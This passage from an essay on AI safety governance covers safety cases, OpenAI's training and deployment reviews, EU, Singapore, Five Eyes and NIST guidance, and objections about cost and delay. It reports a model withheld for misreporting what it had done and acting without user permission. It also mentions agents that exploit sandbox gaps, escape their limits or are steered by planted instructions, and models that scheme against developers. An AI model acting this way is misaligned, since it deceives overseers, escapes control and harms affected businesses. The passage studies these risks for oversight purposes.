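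Three vetoes may offer less protection than they seem to. If each reviewer independently has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if they all read the same summary and it leaves the flaw out, they will miss it every time. The dissent report helps only if its writer examines the systems directly, and the writer works for the same company. OpenAI would also give auditors enough access to check the claims, which may matter more than a third veto.

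A safety case depends on its list of hazards. Mylius argues that without a systematic search, nobody can be very sure that the case covers every significant risk. The training team can use OpenAI's three areas to decide where to look, but it could cover all three and still overlook the sort of false assumption that spoiled Anthropic's tests.

The proposal is also limited to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the training proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of where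 it is now.

His post also describes how tests before release led OpenAI to withhold a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking the user's permission. The company hopes to train the same base model further, so it had an alternative to releasing or abandoning the model. The decision shows that "don't deploy" can be a real option even for a flagship product. It is weaker evidence for scenario analysis, since the problems appeared in tests of the finished model.

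### What official texts ask for

The main official texts come from the European Union, California, Singapore, the Five Eyes security agencies and three American agencies. Few of them are binding:

| Text | Status | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 12 | Binding, but not yet in application | Risk management and automatic logs for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, under a binding law | Risk scenarios for the most capable models |
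| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents (January 2026) | Voluntary | Limits on an agent's powers before deployment |
| Five Eyes guidance on AI agents (May 2026) | Voluntary | Threat modelling and consideration of other solutions |
| American practices for incidents in training and testing (October 2026) | Voluntary | Preparation for agents that exceed their instructions |

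Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest to the full analysis. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then has to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and reassess them using data from actual use. The order of measures is much like the American military's, with design first, then controls, then information and training. The article doesn't require the provider to ask whether the job could be done more safely with a different system or without one.

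Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require the logs to be kept for at least six months. That is long enough for the logs to still exist when a customer complains about a lost parcel. But an event log isn't a complete outcome record, because it doesn't include the analysts' predictions.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that repairs customer tables will usually fall outside both groups.

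The EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Signatories commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and using them to analyse the risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties that the code helps companies meet are legally binding. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its public summary for the code and the framework that California's law requires. This suggests that official requests affect what companies write down, though not necessarily how well they search for hazards.

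Singapore's framework and the Five Eyes guidance are more useful to an ordinary business. The first task in Singapore's framework is to assess and limit risk in advance by choosing suitable uses and restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May. This guidance is the only text in the table that clearly recommends a comparison, as it advises considering other solutions before turning to an agent.

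The newest guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the American standards institute NIST published with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA on 16 October, after the summer's incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the agencies' name for highly capable AI. The document's ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

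The agencies define a *control incident* as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A *near-miss* is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent in the database example empties the customer table to finish its task sooner, that is a control incident, but the agencies treat the same action as instructed if an attacker prompted it by planting an instruction in a customer's record. The distinction helps investigators because the two cases need different repairs. Customers lose the same data in both, so an operator that records only control incidents would have an incomplete record of outcomes.

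Several of the practices correspond to the five steps. Operators should have a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, score the severity of incidents and near-misses, and test their controls before using them. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", a likelihood that developers misjudged in the summer. A team that expects this can't rate "the agent finds a gap in the sandbox" as improbable merely because nobody has seen a gap.

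According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices also include a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. None of these should start until leadership is satisfied. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should preserve the evidence after an incident, check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting, and share near-misses with the government. None of the ten practices is about comparing alternatives.

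Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies recommend channels for outsiders to report incidents, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require a developer to tell a business that an escaped agent has broken into its systems.

### Cost, delay and paperwork

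The usual objection to such requirements is cost. As Eurasia Review points out, independent tests, protected logs and careful reports need expertise and equipment, and a standard that only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and share dangerous failures. The article suggests common templates, shared test facilities and narrow reporting rules. Mylius adds that a team using STPA can begin with the losses it most wants to avoid and doesn't have to cover everything at once. A complete safety case for a training run is expensive, but that is a poor argument against inexpensive checks like those that would have exposed the false assumption in Anthropic's tests.

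Delay is a more serious objection for companies in a race. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models and says that pausing in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But most of the delay in that case came from stopping work after a safeguard had failed. A scenario analysis that delays a training run by one day saves time on average if it lowers the chance of an 11-day halt by more than about 9 percentage points. A smaller reduction would justify the analysis if harm to outsiders were also counted.

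This reply works less well for a company that expects its rivals to skip the analysis without consequences. On 30 November, OpenAI therefore proposed common standards, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could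 agree on a better measure.

The complaint about paperwork is partly a doubt that anyone can write an honest safety case for such systems. OpenAI says it will be hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks companies are unlikely to produce cases that give high assurance, since they would need very strong security and a way to deal with models that scheme against their developers. Mylius replies that the scenarios would improve a company's estimate of the risk even if the company goes ahead without a convincing case.

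That seems right as long as people use the scenarios to change or test something. For example, somebody can test the entry "the test machine is offline" by trying to connect to the internet from that machine before the agent starts. An entry like "the team has considered containment risks" gives them nothing to test, and the critics are right to call it paperwork.
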